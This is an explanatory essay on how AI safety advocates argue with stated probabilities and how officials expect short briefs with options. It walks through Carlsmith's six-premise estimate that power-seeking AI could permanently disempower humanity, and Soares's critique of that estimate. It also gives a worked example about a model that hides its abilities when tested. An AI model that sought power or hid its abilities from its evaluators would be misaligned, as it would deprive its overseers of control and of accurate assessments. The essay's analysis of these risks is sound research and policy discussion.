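# How AI safety advocates argue and how government officials expect to be briefed

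## Who the two groups are and how each writes

AI safety is a field of research and advocacy that aims to prevent or reduce harm from artificial intelligence. Its best-known advocates worry most about existential risk, the chance that AI kills everyone or leaves humanity with no say over its future, and they want governments to act before that happens. Many of them learned to argue on internet forums, where a good post lays out a long chain of reasoning and gives probabilities for the main claims. They hope to persuade officials in ministries, legislatures and intelligence agencies, who have many other papers to read. Most of these officials expect a few pages, with sources, about something they have to decide or explain to the person who decides.

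### The rationalist community

The forum habits come mostly from the rationalist community, the writers and readers around the website LessWrong and related blogs who try to reason with explicit probabilities and correct for known biases in human thinking. They care a great deal about evidence, so the name has little to do with the rationalism of Descartes, who thought that reason alone could yield knowledge. The community grew out of Overcoming Bias, a blog that the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky started in November 2006. Yudkowsky wrote roughly 700 posts on how to think, which readers call the Sequences, and in 2009 he founded LessWrong for their readers. Scott Alexander's blog Slate Star Codex and Yudkowsky's very long Harry Potter fan fiction brought in more people.

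People on LessWrong expect each other to know this material. The *New User's Guide to LessWrong* compares it to the calculus that everyone at a mathematics conference takes for granted. Moderators read every first post before it goes live to look for signs that the author understands the basics, and they hold newcomers who write about AI to an especially high standard. A writer who has spent years there gets used to readers who already accept the early steps of an argument, which causes a problem when writing for other people. Rationalists call the number of steps between what a reader already accepts and the conclusion the "inferential distance".

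AI was part of LessWrong from the start. Yudkowsky had already co-founded the organisation that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the same moderator says that one of Yudkowsky's "ulterior motives" for it was to help people think about AI. The Transformer article *The perils of AI safety's insularity* traces modern alignment research (the attempt to make AI systems act in line with human values) back to his work.

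Effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to find out where money and effort do the most good, overlaps heavily with both. It began with causes like malaria nets and deworming and later made AI one of its top priorities. According to Transformer, Coefficient Giving, the best-known funder with ties to the movement, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups that work on the arrival of transformative AI. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, so the magazine isn't favoring its funder when it criticizes the field.

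Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, argue that these circles have merged into a single "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They studied four things that sustain it: forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They open with a student who joins a reading group, finds the forums, takes a job at an AI company and still reads safety research on the forums in the evenings. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on their study to warn that a field that relies on close networks, shared jargon and personal reputation can end up with everybody thinking alike, and that outsiders have no easy way to check its claims.

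The merger isn't complete, though. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that effective altruists who worked across more than ten causes were lukewarm about longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present choices. They also rated AI risk as less promising than some of the movement's other causes.

Many AI safety advocates write forum posts instead of journal articles, partly because posts are faster to publish. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, and that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years anywhere else. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, once asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual machine learning venues. They told him that they already worked with everyone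 they wanted to talk to, that they didn't know how to write such papers, and that they were busy and nobody wanted to. If that is right, some advocates had little practice in writing for outsiders long before they first dealt with civil servants.

### Researchers outside it

Many AI safety researchers do not belong to the rationalist community. They don't post on LessWrong or call themselves effective altruists, and plenty have no particular view about extinction. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and found a lot of work that an aviation safety engineer would recognise. The largest group of papers dealt with noisy data and outliers, and the smallest with undesirable behaviour by the AI system itself, which includes the classic forum question of whether a system would let people correct it.

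The method pushes the result somewhat in that direction. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched for words like "robust" as well as "safe" and "align", which brings in many ordinary machine learning papers, though they then dropped those that gave no safety motive. Their search stopped in November 2023 and left out LessWrong and its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum, so the review can't show what share of safety researchers are rationalists. It does show that a large literature exists outside the forums, and Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh report that some people who work on safe AI dislike having the existential framing attached to them.

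People disagree about whether all of this counts as one field. One definition of AI safety covers any project that aims to reduce harm from AI. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) calls that definition simple and appealing, but argues that it doesn't fit well with how many people and organisations in the field talk.

The sources of funding have changed too. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a forum post based on its author's own data, puts government funding ahead of philanthropy from around 2023, as public bodies in Britain, Canada, Australia, the United States and the European Union began to pay for research. These figures show little about how the newer researchers argue, but they are one more reason not to treat "AI safety researcher" as a synonym for "rationalist".

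### Priors, updates, calibration and p(doom)

The *New User's Guide to LessWrong* says that a LessWrong user would give something "a 1% chance or lower" where another writer would call it "extremely unlikely". The model for this style is Bayes' rule, a theorem about how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. A "prior" is the probability someone gives a claim before seeing the evidence, and to "update" is to change that probability after seeing it.

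A researcher might start with a prior of 10% that a new AI model hides some of its abilities when people test it. A test then gives an odd result that turns up in 60% of models that hide abilities and 20% of models that don't, so it is three times as likely if the model is hiding something. Out of 1,000 models, 100 would hide abilities, and 60 of those would give the odd result. Of the other 900, 180 would give it too. Since 60 of the 240 odd results would come from models that hide abilities, the researcher's estimate rises to 25%.

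Odds make the sum quicker:

prior odds × likelihood ratio = new odds
1 to 9 × 3 = 3 to 9, which is 25%

The evidence greatly raised the researcher's estimate that the claim is true, but the claim is still probably false. When the prior is low, "three times likelier" sounds more damning than it is.

A normal result would have lowered the probability to about 5% (40 models out of 760). The average of the 25% and the 5%, weighted by how often each result occurs, is the original 10%. Rationalists call this conservation of expected evidence. In an argument, it means that if no result of a test could have lowered someone's confidence, the actual result can't raise it.

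Calibration is the match between the probabilities a person states and how often the claims turn out true. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives things a 70% chance, about seven in ten of them happen. Checking this takes many settled predictions, and good calibration alone doesn't make a forecaster useful. Someone who gives every coin toss a 50% chance of heads is perfectly calibrated but provides no useful information. The forums encourage people to practise. *Predict responses to the "existential risk from AI" survey* concerned a survey that had asked about 117 people who worked on long-term AI issues how large they thought the risk was, and 44 had answered. Before the results were published, the post invited readers to guess the mean and the median and to record their own probabilities, which a ministry would probably not do in a public consultation. One reader posted separate guesses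 for each organisation.

The most famous number of this kind is p(doom), the informal name for a person's probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. One often-cited figure comes from a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues. *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, a question on an effective altruism forum, reports that the AI researchers surveyed gave a median probability of about 5% to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. Two people who quote a p(doom) may well mean different things by it. One may count only extinction while the other includes a permanent loss of human control, and often neither gives a date or says whether the number assumes that very advanced AI gets built. An official who hears "10%" from one and "50%" from the other can't tell, without asking, how much they really disagree.

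### The officials and the people they work for

An official is a civil servant or other government employee who advises or makes decisions. Lawmakers are elected members of a legislature, and legislative staff work for them. Most British ministers are also lawmakers, but the heads of US departments are not. Any of these people might receive a paper about AI risk, and they would want different things from it.

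The first person to open an advocate's paper is often a civil servant who drafts advice for ministers. In Britain, this person may have to turn the paper into a submission, the formal document that asks a minister for a decision. *Making decisions in government*, a guide for ministers from the Institute for Government, a think tank, describes the usual contents: why the minister has to decide, several options with their risks and benefits, and a recommendation, with most of the evidence in an annex. The civil servant needs material that fits this form, such as an action the department has the power to take, a rough cost, and sources that a colleague in the legal or finance team can check. If the advocate argues that AI might end the world but proposes no action, the civil servant has to work all of this out.

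A minister needs enough information to make a decision and defend it. Sir Patrick McLoughlin, a former cabinet minister, told the Institute for Government that the department already has its experts and that a minister's job is to take a political decision on the options they offer. Decisions can be made very quickly. Tracey Crouch, a former junior minister, recalled a conversation in the morning, a recommendation in the afternoon and a decision by the evening. Other ministers may have to agree as well, so a paper has to make sense to people who missed the first conversation. Not all ministers want the shortest version. David Davis complained about getting a two-page summary on top of a five- or ten-page document, then a one-page summary, then a handwritten note, and he suspected his officials of using the layers to control what he knew.

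A legislative staffer in the US Congress may cover technology along with several unrelated subjects, and will pass on to the lawmaker only a small part of what comes in. A briefing is more useful to the staffer if it connects the idea to something the lawmaker can do soon, such as propose an amendment, ask a question at a hearing, or write to an agency. The staffer will also want to know who opposes the idea and how voters at home would react, which British civil servants would normally leave out of a submission.

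Intelligence analysts estimate what is happening or likely to happen, and by convention they leave policy choices to others, so a recommendation is of little use to them. They want to know where a claim comes from, how good the source is, which parts are evidence and which are inference, and what else could explain the same facts. Of all these readers, analysts probably have the most in common with LessWrong regulars and would be the least bothered by a stated probability.

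Evidence about one of these people may not hold for another. Recollections by former British ministers can show what some ministers wanted from their own officials, but we can learn very little from them about a 26-year-old staffer in Washington reading a pressure group's paper. If an experiment found that analysts reason better with percentages, it wouldn't show that ministers do. Readers who hold the same job can also differ, as Crouch and Davis did.

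The comparison below is between a typical LessWrong post on AI risk and a typical brief for a minister. A brief is any short paper that prepares a minister, lawmaker or senior official for a decision or a meeting.

| | Forum post | Brief |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To work out what is true and let readers find the mistakes | To get a decision, or to prepare someone for a meeting |
| Length | As long as the argument needs; 5,000 words is nothing unusual | A few pages at most, with the evidence in annexes |
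| Order | Often premises first and conclusion late; moderators ask newcomers for a clear introduction but give regulars more licence | The decision first, the recommendation close behind, then options and reasons |
| Sources | Links to earlier posts and to papers; the author's own reasoning carries much of the weight | Published research, official figures and legal advice that a colleague can check |
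| Doubt | Percentages, often a note at the top on how sure the author is, and what would change the author's mind | Words such as "likely", and a list of risks under each option |
| Who answers for it | The author, sometimes under a pseudonym, to readers who vote and reply | Officials answer for the advice inside the department; the minister answers for the decision in public |

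## The case for writing out every step with its probability

Defenders of the forum style believe that its percentages and long chains of reasoning help the reader. A reader can compare a percentage with what happens later, which is hard to do with a phrase like "a serious risk". If the writer sets out every step, anyone who disagrees can point to the step they reject. And when a writer says they are only 60% sure of a claim, it is harder for others to repeat it as established fact.

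### Reasoning transparency

The best-known guide to this way of writing is one that Luke Muehlhauser (2017) wrote for Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving. He calls it reasoning transparency, which means showing how you reached a conclusion, how confident you are in it and what would change your mind. Muehlhauser thinks readers want to know how much an analysis should change their views. To judge that, they need to know how the author did the research, what shortcuts they took and how far to trust each claim. He complains that many scientists give little idea of how sure they are, and that some cite an entire book without a page number.

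Muehlhauser wants authors to open with a summary that links to the longer sections, make clear which considerations matter most, and state how confident they are in each major claim and what supports it. He suggests giving a probability where a claim matters enough to justify the effort, partly because people interpret words like "plausible" differently. For a side point, "likely" is good enough.

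A claim can have weak support as long as the author admits it. Muehlhauser once guessed that a better way of measuring sleep would cost $2 million to $20 million to develop, but said that his cost figures came from vague memories of conversations and might be wrong by a factor of ten. Without that warning, the estimate would look like the result of a proper costing. Elsewhere he put "Supposedly (I haven't checked)" before a claim about how well two measures of sleep agree, and he points out that scientific papers rarely include such phrases.

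Forum writers have a similar custom, the "epistemic status", a short note at the top of a post. *Epistemic status*, an explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a definition under which the note covers how confident the author is, how much reputation they would stake on the post and what tests the idea has passed. The author of *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), for example, was "reasonably confident (75%)" that the post's claims were largely correct. Many of these notes are less useful. One LessWrong user, in *Feature idea: epistemic status*, gives "Casual" as a real example and complains that authors mostly use the note to show off their wit.

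*Communicate your epistemic status shifts* quotes the journalist Ezra Klein, who raised a more serious problem on a podcast. He wondered whether "epistemic status, 60%" above 5,000 words of very aggressive argument makes readers more careful or makes them think such a self-critical writer must be right. An experiment could settle that. But even if the note does make them careful, readers can't tell from one number which of the many claims the author doubts. That is a reason to give a probability for each step.

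Numbers also let people score forecasts. One common method is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave 70% to an event that happens scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, while one who gave it 30% scores 0.49. Nobody can score "likely" without first deciding what number it stands for. Nobody would be alive to score a forecast of extinction if it happened, but the method can work for the steps that would come first.

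### Carlsmith's six premises

The standard example of a full chain is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report by Joe Carlsmith (2021), a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith estimated how likely it is that humanity permanently loses power to AI systems by 2070. He considered systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand fairly well what they could do with power over people. He split the argument into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones were true.

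| Premise | Probability if the rows above are true | Chance that everything so far is true |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
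| The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, or about 5%

Carlsmith's 40% estimate for permanent loss of power assumes that AI systems have already done more than a trillion dollars of damage, which he compares to about six Hurricane Katrinas. Even then, he thought it more likely than not that people would regain control.

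He gives reasons for each number, so a reader can replace one without starting again. He left a 20% chance that the incentives would be weak, mainly because collections of specialised tools might do most jobs just as well as a system that plans. Companies now compete to sell AI agents, so a reader in 2026 might put the chance of strong incentives close to 100%. That would raise the overall probability only from 5.1% to 6.4%.

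Carlsmith asked readers to hold the numbers "very lightly". He gave them because he thought the phrase "significant risk" would communicate his view less well and make productive disagreement harder. Open Philanthropy likewise told his report's reviewers, in its *Alignment report reviewer questions*, that even rough probabilities were better than words like "plausible". Carlsmith chose 2070 partly because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right, though he admitted that his premises weren't precise enough for a prediction market. He also warned that the people he talked to most about AI risk were friends and colleagues who already worried about it.

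His 5% covers only AI disasters that fit all six premises, so an official would be wrong to quote it as "the risk from AI." He left out cases where people use AI to seize power, for instance, and he would have added a percentage point or two for power-seeking that doesn't fit all the premises.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to above 10%. The health economist Bates, who studied the chain for the forecasting contest entry *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, could find no new figures for the separate premises. Readers can therefore see that Carlsmith became more worried, but not which part of the argument changed his mind. The main advantage of a chain is supposed to be that it lets readers see this.

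Small changes can explain a jump of that size. If you add ten percentage points to each of the first five premises and leave the last one alone, the overall probability is about 12%. If you subtract ten points from each instead, it is about 2%.

0.75 × 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.75 × 0.50 × 0.95 = 0.120
0.55 × 0.70 × 0.30 × 0.55 × 0.30 × 0.95 = 0.018

Few people could explain why one of these premises deserves 40% and not 50%, yet together such choices change the answer by a factor of more than six. Carlsmith ran a wider test with his own low and high estimates, and the results ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He also told readers that his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. A difference between 5% and 8% means very little in a chain like this. Whether a number this unstable can justify a law is a separate dispute, but because Carlsmith showed his working, an official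 at least knows how unstable it is.

### Where two people part

Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, praised the report but thought its answer was far too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he used a shorter, three-premise version from Carlsmith's appendix and got 77%. When he went through all six premises quickly, he gave them 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%.

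An official who sees only the totals, 5% and 69%, learns only that Soares is much more worried. The probabilities for each step explain why. If Carlsmith had adopted only Soares's view of when such systems will become possible, his total would have risen from 5% to just under 7%. If he had instead adopted Soares's figures for how hard it is to build safe systems and for whether the damage would grow into permanent loss of control, it would have risen to about 27%. Their disagreement about timing therefore mattered much less than their disagreement about those two steps.

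Soares and Carlsmith differed on how hard it would be to build safe systems. Soares expected a scramble in which a team under pressure deploys something it knows to be dangerous, perhaps because a rival state has already stolen a copy. The hope that alignment will turn out to be easy sounded to him like "maybe my code won't have bugs". Carlsmith expected researchers to have years of practice with weaker systems first, and to learn from what went wrong.

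They also disagreed about whether an AI disaster would serve as a useful warning. Soares thought that an AI able to do a trillion dollars of damage would probably be able to take over, so humanity might never get a warning. If it did get one, he expected governments to waste it, as he thought they had wasted the lessons of COVID-19. Carlsmith pointed to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, much smaller disasters that provoked a strong reaction against nuclear power. But he was already thinking of revising his figure for permanent loss of control, because the scenarios in which AI does huge damage might overlap more than he had assumed with those in which it takes over.

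Officials know more than most AI researchers about how governments behave after a disaster, so they can assess that part of the argument themselves even if they can't judge how hard alignment is.

Other researchers have used the premises in the same way. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) has an appendix that matches its claims to Carlsmith's premises, so a reader can see which ones the evidence bears on. Bates searched two forums for models of AI catastrophe with explicit steps and a probability for each, and found eleven. One was Carlsmith's, and the other ten were reviews of it in which people gave their own probabilities.

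That supports the idea that a chain invites specific disagreement. It also suggests that full chains were rare, even among people known for writing them, and that nearly everyone who used the method had borrowed the same six steps. Readers can easily overlook what a chain leaves out. Carlsmith later wrote that high-level arguments for AI risk, including his own report to some extent, seldom cover in detail an AI's motives or the trade-offs it would face before it tried to take power.

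### Does splitting a claim make it look unlikely?

Soares also objected to the method itself. If an author splits a claim into n steps and tries to look reasonably unsure about each, the answer tends towards 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the subject. That is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares worried that it came mostly from this effect.

Yudkowsky had named this the multiple-stage fallacy some years earlier. His example was the election forecaster Nate Silver, who had split Donald Trump's path to the 2016 Republican nomination into six stages and thought Trump would fail at one of them. Yudkowsky, quoted in Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), says people forget that each probability should assume all the earlier stages have happened, or don't change their minds enough when they imagine it. They overlook other routes to the same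 result. They also avoid extreme probabilities, so a sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by listing enough stages.

It is easy to underestimate the first of these mistakes. Suppose governments will turn out to be either good or bad at handling AI, with a 50% chance of each. If they are bad at it, each of two steps towards disaster has a 90% chance of happening. If they are good at it, each has a 10% chance. Seen from today, each step has a 50% chance, so a careless forecaster multiplies 50% by 50% and gets 25%. The right answer is 41%:

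0.5 × (0.9 × 0.9) + 0.5 × (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.41

If the first step happens, governments are probably bad at this, so the chance of the second step rises from 50% to 82%. Someone who imagines the first step without drawing that conclusion will arrive at a probability that is far too low.

Carlsmith replied that some claims do need many things to go right or wrong, such as a prediction that someone will win the lottery and, shortly afterwards, get hit by lightning while a shark eats them. He thought the skill lies in finding how many steps an argument really has. His three-premise version (65%, 35% and 20%) also came to about 5%, although fewer steps should give a higher answer if Soares is right. This is a weak test, because Carlsmith had tried to keep the two versions consistent and admitted that he had got used to thinking in six premises.

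Kaufman had a personal reason to reply, because Yudkowsky had called his estimate for cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) a "ridiculous and egregious" case of the fallacy. Kaufman answered that he had made each probability depend on the earlier ones, and that he had wanted cryonics to work. He also defended the method in general, saying that businesses do much better when they estimate how many customers will get through each stage of a sale than when they guess the final number. But a business can check its estimates against last month's sales, and nobody has that kind of record for AI takeovers.

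Bates's survey gives a rough idea of the effect's size. He asked 42 people interested in AI risk for a probability at each step, and also for their overall probability that an out-of-control AI causes a catastrophe once someone has built human-level AI. The average answers for the separate steps multiplied out to 18.7%, while the average direct answer was 23.2%. Among the 14 who called themselves at least marginally expert, the figures were 29.6% and 39.1%. Splitting the question lowered the answer by about a fifth for the whole group and a quarter for the experts. The same people answered both questions and may have tried to be consistent, so the true effect could be larger, but it would have to be much larger to explain the gap between Carlsmith and Soares.

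Soares suggested that forecasters should also write a chain of steps for the opposite conclusion. In his example, humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment is fairly easy and AI researchers take it seriously. Probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% for these conditions give a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith found this helpful but doubted that survival needs all three. An author can also raise a probability by listing many separate ways for something to happen, a mistake that *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* treats as the reverse of the multiple-stage fallacy Yudkowsky described.

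None of this makes a single overall guess more reliable. As Carlsmith says, someone who only names a final probability may be relying on the same steps without noticing. An official who receives a chain of steps can reasonably ask the author for a shorter version and for the chain that leads to the opposite answer. If the resulting probabilities differ widely, the official should give the headline number little weight.

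### What an average hides

Bates mainly argued that a single number hides how widely the risk might vary. He gave 1.6% as his best estimate, far below the 18.7% obtained by multiplying the average answers, and concluded that the risk is more likely than not to be under 3%.

A small example shows how both can come from the same beliefs. Suppose a catastrophe needs three steps, and we think the true probability of each is equally likely to be 90% or 10%. The average for each step is 50%, and 50% × 50% × 50% is 12.5%. But there are four possible situations.

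| Steps with a 90% probability | How likely this situation is | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 1 in 8 | 72.9% |
| Two | 3 in 8 | 8.1% |
| One | 3 in 8 | 0.9% |
| None | 1 in 8 | 0.1% |

The average risk is still 12.5%, but in seven cases out of eight the true risk is lower than that, and in half of them it is under 1%. One weak step is enough to make the catastrophe unlikely. Bates thinks people find this hard to judge by intuition, and that AI safety researchers therefore overestimate the risk.

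His conclusion goes too far for anyone who has to decide now. An insurer who can't tell which of the four situations is real has to charge for the average risk, 12.5%, and a government deciding how much to spend on prevention is in much the same position. The example also treats the three doubts as unrelated. If the three steps are either all 90% likely or all 10% likely, the average risk rises to 36.5%. Bates admits that his result depends on particular assumptions about how the steps fit together.

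The spread is most useful for deciding what to find out next. Bates recommends more research into whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world, and less argument about the average. He doesn't treat 1.6% as negligible. He would have to think very hard about donating bone marrow to save a stranger if a doctor told him it carried a 1.6% chance of killing him.

Carlsmith put his 5% estimate in the abstract and his range of 1% to 40% in a footnote, where far fewer people will see it. A writer who follows Muehlhauser's advice should put the range next to the estimate.

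### The cost of length

Writing all of this out makes for a long document. Carlsmith's section on probabilities starts on page 47, and a reader who wants the other side must also read Soares's comments and Carlsmith's replies. It also takes the writer time. Muehlhauser's model of transparency is the charity evaluator GiveWell's review of the Against Malaria Foundation, which has 125 endnotes and gives a source or other explanation for nearly every claim. He says that for most analysts, doing this would take more effort than it's worth.

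Open Philanthropy had already reached a similar conclusion about its own work. In *Update on How We're Thinking about Openness and Information Sharing*, it decided that explaining nearly everything was the right goal for GiveWell, which exists to advise the public, but not for itself. It also stopped publishing detailed accounts of most grants by default, as it explains in *Why We Don't Write in Detail About Every Grant*.

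The usual reply is that most readers need only the summary, and the full text is there for whoever has to check it. Carlsmith's abstract fits all six premises and the estimate into one paragraph. A busy official could read that in a minute, but it contains no decision for the official to make, so the worked example later on has to do more than shorten the argument.

Forum writers followed these customs inconsistently in 2025 and 2026. Ten years after Yudkowsky named the multiple-stage fallacy, effective altruists were still multiplying the probabilities of stages to argue that the risk from AI is low, and critics were still accusing them of the fallacy. At least one LessWrong user complained that people now allege the fallacy without checking whether anyone has committed it. Yudkowsky and Soares called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An official who asks advocates why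 they are worried may therefore get six conditional probabilities from one and a flat prediction from another.

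## The case for the short brief with options

A civil servant couldn't put either of those answers in front of a minister as it stands, because neither gives the minister anything to decide. Defenders of the official style think the writer should name a decision, compare a few options and recommend one, so that a busy reader with no special knowledge can choose a course and defend it in public. Most of the rules for these papers that look fussy have a practical reason.

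### A template from a British department

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs Britain's benefits and state pensions, released its guidance and blank template for submissions to ministers in response to a freedom of information request (*Freedom of Information request 248/2011*, 2011). Parts of the guidance have dated. Officials had to say how each proposal fitted the agreement between the two parties then in coalition, and they couldn't put boxes on the page because ministers read submissions on a BlackBerry. The layout, however, is typical of ministerial submissions.

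| Part | What the official writes |
|---|---|
| Title | What the paper is about, in plain English |
| Issue | The decision, the main points and the effect on spending, in at most 100 words |
| Recommendation | What the minister should do: approve something, choose an option or simply read |
| Timing | Routine (typically five working days) or urgent, with a deadline |
| Discussion | Background, options and arguments, in at most two pages |
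| Clearance | The most senior official who approved the paper, and the teams that agreed to it |
| Annexes | Further detail, with a list |

Everything from the title to the timing has to fit on the first page. A minister who reads only that page still knows what officials want, roughly what it would cost and when they need an answer. The discussion gives the reasons. DWP wanted a minister to read the whole submission in less than five minutes.

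In those two pages, officials had to consider nine subjects, including cost, legal problems, press coverage and what Parliament would need to hear. They could delete any that didn't apply. They got one sentence of instruction on evidence, which was to make a recommendation that "is backed by the relevant evidence or at least refers to it". The only example of a risk is damage to the department's reputation. A LessWrong regular would reasonably find this thin. None of the nine headings covers how confident the officials are or what would change their minds, which Muehlhauser thinks every reader needs to know.

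Where it made sense, officials also had to include a "do nothing" option and say what it would cost. This may be the most useful line on the form for AI safety advocates. They can use it to describe what could happen if the government doesn't act, and the minister can compare that with the cost of acting. The description has to be short, though, and an official will want to know how the advocate worked it out.

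The template warns that ministers rarely have time for long annexes, so anything outside the main submission "probably will not be read". That weakens the usual defence of long documents with short summaries. Analysts and lawyers in the department may well read an annex, but the minister probably won't. If a submission gave Carlsmith's 5% and left his range, which runs up to about 40%, to an annex, the minister would see a much firmer estimate than Carlsmith gave.

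DWP had a separate format for meetings. A minister meeting an AI safety group would get a one-page note with the aims of the meeting, short profiles of any visitors the minister didn't know, the arguments for and against what they want, and a list of "elephant traps". *Working with Ministers* (Jary and Bryant-Smith, 2015), a handbook for British civil servants, defines these as awkward subjects that will probably come up and things the minister must avoid saying. Visitors should therefore assume that someone has already told the minister where their case is weak. Someone other than the drafter also had to check every figure in the pack, which seems hard to do for a p(doom) estimate.

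### New Zealand and the United States

New Zealand's current rules are much the same. The Policy Project, a unit in the prime minister's department, tries to improve officials' advice. Its *Writing for Ministers and Cabinet* (2025) says that ministers expect a short briefing to fit on two pages, and that a paper for the whole Cabinet should stay under ten. It also tells officials to trim their information and then trim it again.

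Writers decide what to cut by using a method called Context, Trigger, Question. The context is the subject, the trigger is the reason it has come up now, and the question is what the paper will answer. In the Policy Project's example, an outbreak of disease is harming a community. People are ill because there are too few services to manage it, and a review has recommended changes. The question is how the government can best help the service reach more people. The writer can leave out anything that doesn't help answer that question.

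Long arguments about AI risk can easily lack a reason to act now. The possibility that humanity will lose power to AI systems by 2070 gives a minister reason to worry, but no obvious reason to decide anything this month. A bill before Parliament, a recent accident or an international meeting next week would provide that reason.

New Zealand's Cabinet Manual, the official guide to how its government works, requires advice to be "free and frank". Officials must give their honest professional opinion even if the minister won't like it, though they should also understand the government's priorities and its political position. A Cabinet paper, by contrast, presents the minister's position to other ministers. Its recommendations have to make sense on their own, since they go into the minutes without the rest of the paper. When a proposal may involve a new law, the agency normally has to attach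 a regulatory impact statement with its own best analysis, which may differ from what the minister proposes, and someone independent has to review it. So agencies can still write long analysis despite the ten-page limit, but it stays separate from the decision.

Officials in the US executive branch write options memos, also called decision memos, which give the president or the head of an agency a few courses of action with the arguments for each. These memos often end with lines on which the reader marks "approve" or "disapprove". A congressional one-pager, written for a lawmaker or the lawmaker's staff, usually describes a problem, makes a specific request, such as support for a bill, and lists other supporters. The two can look alike, but officials who write options memos work for the reader and owe them a fair account of every option. One-pagers often come from groups that want something,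 and nobody expects those groups to include the arguments against their request.

### Why the rules exist

Ministers have very little time for each paper. Jary and Bryant-Smith list what a cabinet minister might take home in the red box, the case that holds the evening's paperwork:

- 15 submissions and 20 briefings
- 25 letters to sign and 15 letters from Cabinet colleagues
- 10 draft answers to questions from Parliament
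- 110 press cuttings
- a draft speech, a parliamentary statement and papers for the next day

At five minutes each, the submissions take an hour and a quarter and the briefings another hour and 40 minutes. The handbook cites an experienced private secretary (the official who manages a minister's paperwork) on what really happens. By morning the minister has signed five letters and read a speech and one submission. Another submission is lost behind the cooker, and everything else is untouched.

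Private secretaries also routinely put their own summary on top of a submission. If the main points don't stand out, someone who knows the subject less well than the author will have to pick them. A writer who sends 20 pages because the details matter may lose control over which details the minister sees.

British ministers are rarely experts in the subjects their departments handle. Jary and Bryant-Smith compare a minister to a magistrate, a lay judge who brings common sense to a case while a clerk advises on the law. This is a good reason not to send a minister a chain of argument like Carlsmith's, because the minister would have to judge how hard it is to build AI systems that don't seek power. A minister's job is to decide what the government should do given that the experts disagree. The officials who advise the minister may still need the full chain.

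The rule about options protects the minister from being sold the adviser's preferred option. Officials should compare the three or four best options, always including "do nothing", and give the weaknesses of the one they prefer and the strengths of the ones they reject. The handbook describes this balance as "more persuasive and defensible than bias". It also helps the minister answer opponents in Parliament, who will probably favour one of the rejected options. Soares similarly told forecasters to write out the chain of steps for the opposite conclusion as well.

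Jary and Bryant-Smith suggest that writers imagine a sceptical minister who keeps asking "Says who?" and "So what?" Muehlhauser's rules cover "Says who?" thoroughly but barely address "So what?", because he was concerned with how much a reader should believe. An advocate who follows only his advice could write an honest paper that gives a minister nothing to act on.

Clearance slows departments down, but it can prevent embarrassing mistakes. If a minister promises to make AI companies test their models, and government lawyers then find that no existing law allows it, the minister has to withdraw the promise in public. The lawyers' names on the submission show that somebody asked them first. The submission also stays on file, so a later minister or a public inquiry can find out what officials advised and who agreed to it. A conversation over coffee leaves no such record, even if it changes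 the minister's mind.

### Do submissions hide what officials don't know?

In *Submissions of authority* (2017), an article for the magazine Civil Service World, former civil servant Andrew Greenway doubted that submissions lead to good decisions. He did credit them with setting out an argument well, making teams talk to each other and leaving a permanent record. He also thought a short paper was perfect for narrow questions. If there are only three ways to change a regulation, and one is illegal and another is stupid, a page or so is enough to show the minister why officials recommend the third.

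Greenway's main complaint was about decisions whose outcomes nobody knows. Events may combine in hundreds of ways, but a typical submission still offers a few options with some risks attached to each. He called this "just guessing at stuff". Officials know that no paper can cover such a question adequately, he wrote, but the format makes them act as if one could. The minister often can't see the assumptions behind their recommendation, and so can't challenge them.

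AI policy has many questions like this. A submission might offer a minister a voluntary code, a legal duty to test new models or a ban on the largest training runs. The best option depends on how quickly AI improves, what other countries do and whether companies would move abroad. If officials assume that companies would stay but don't say so, the minister may choose the ban without knowing that the case for it depends on that assumption.

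Greenway also thought that submissions help the careers of people who write well, whether or not those people get anything done. Submissions arrive late, too. He had seen them go round a department for months while teams fought over the wording in comments, often without the minister knowing that anyone was working on the subject. By the time the paper arrived, the minister had to accept either the recommendation or a delay.

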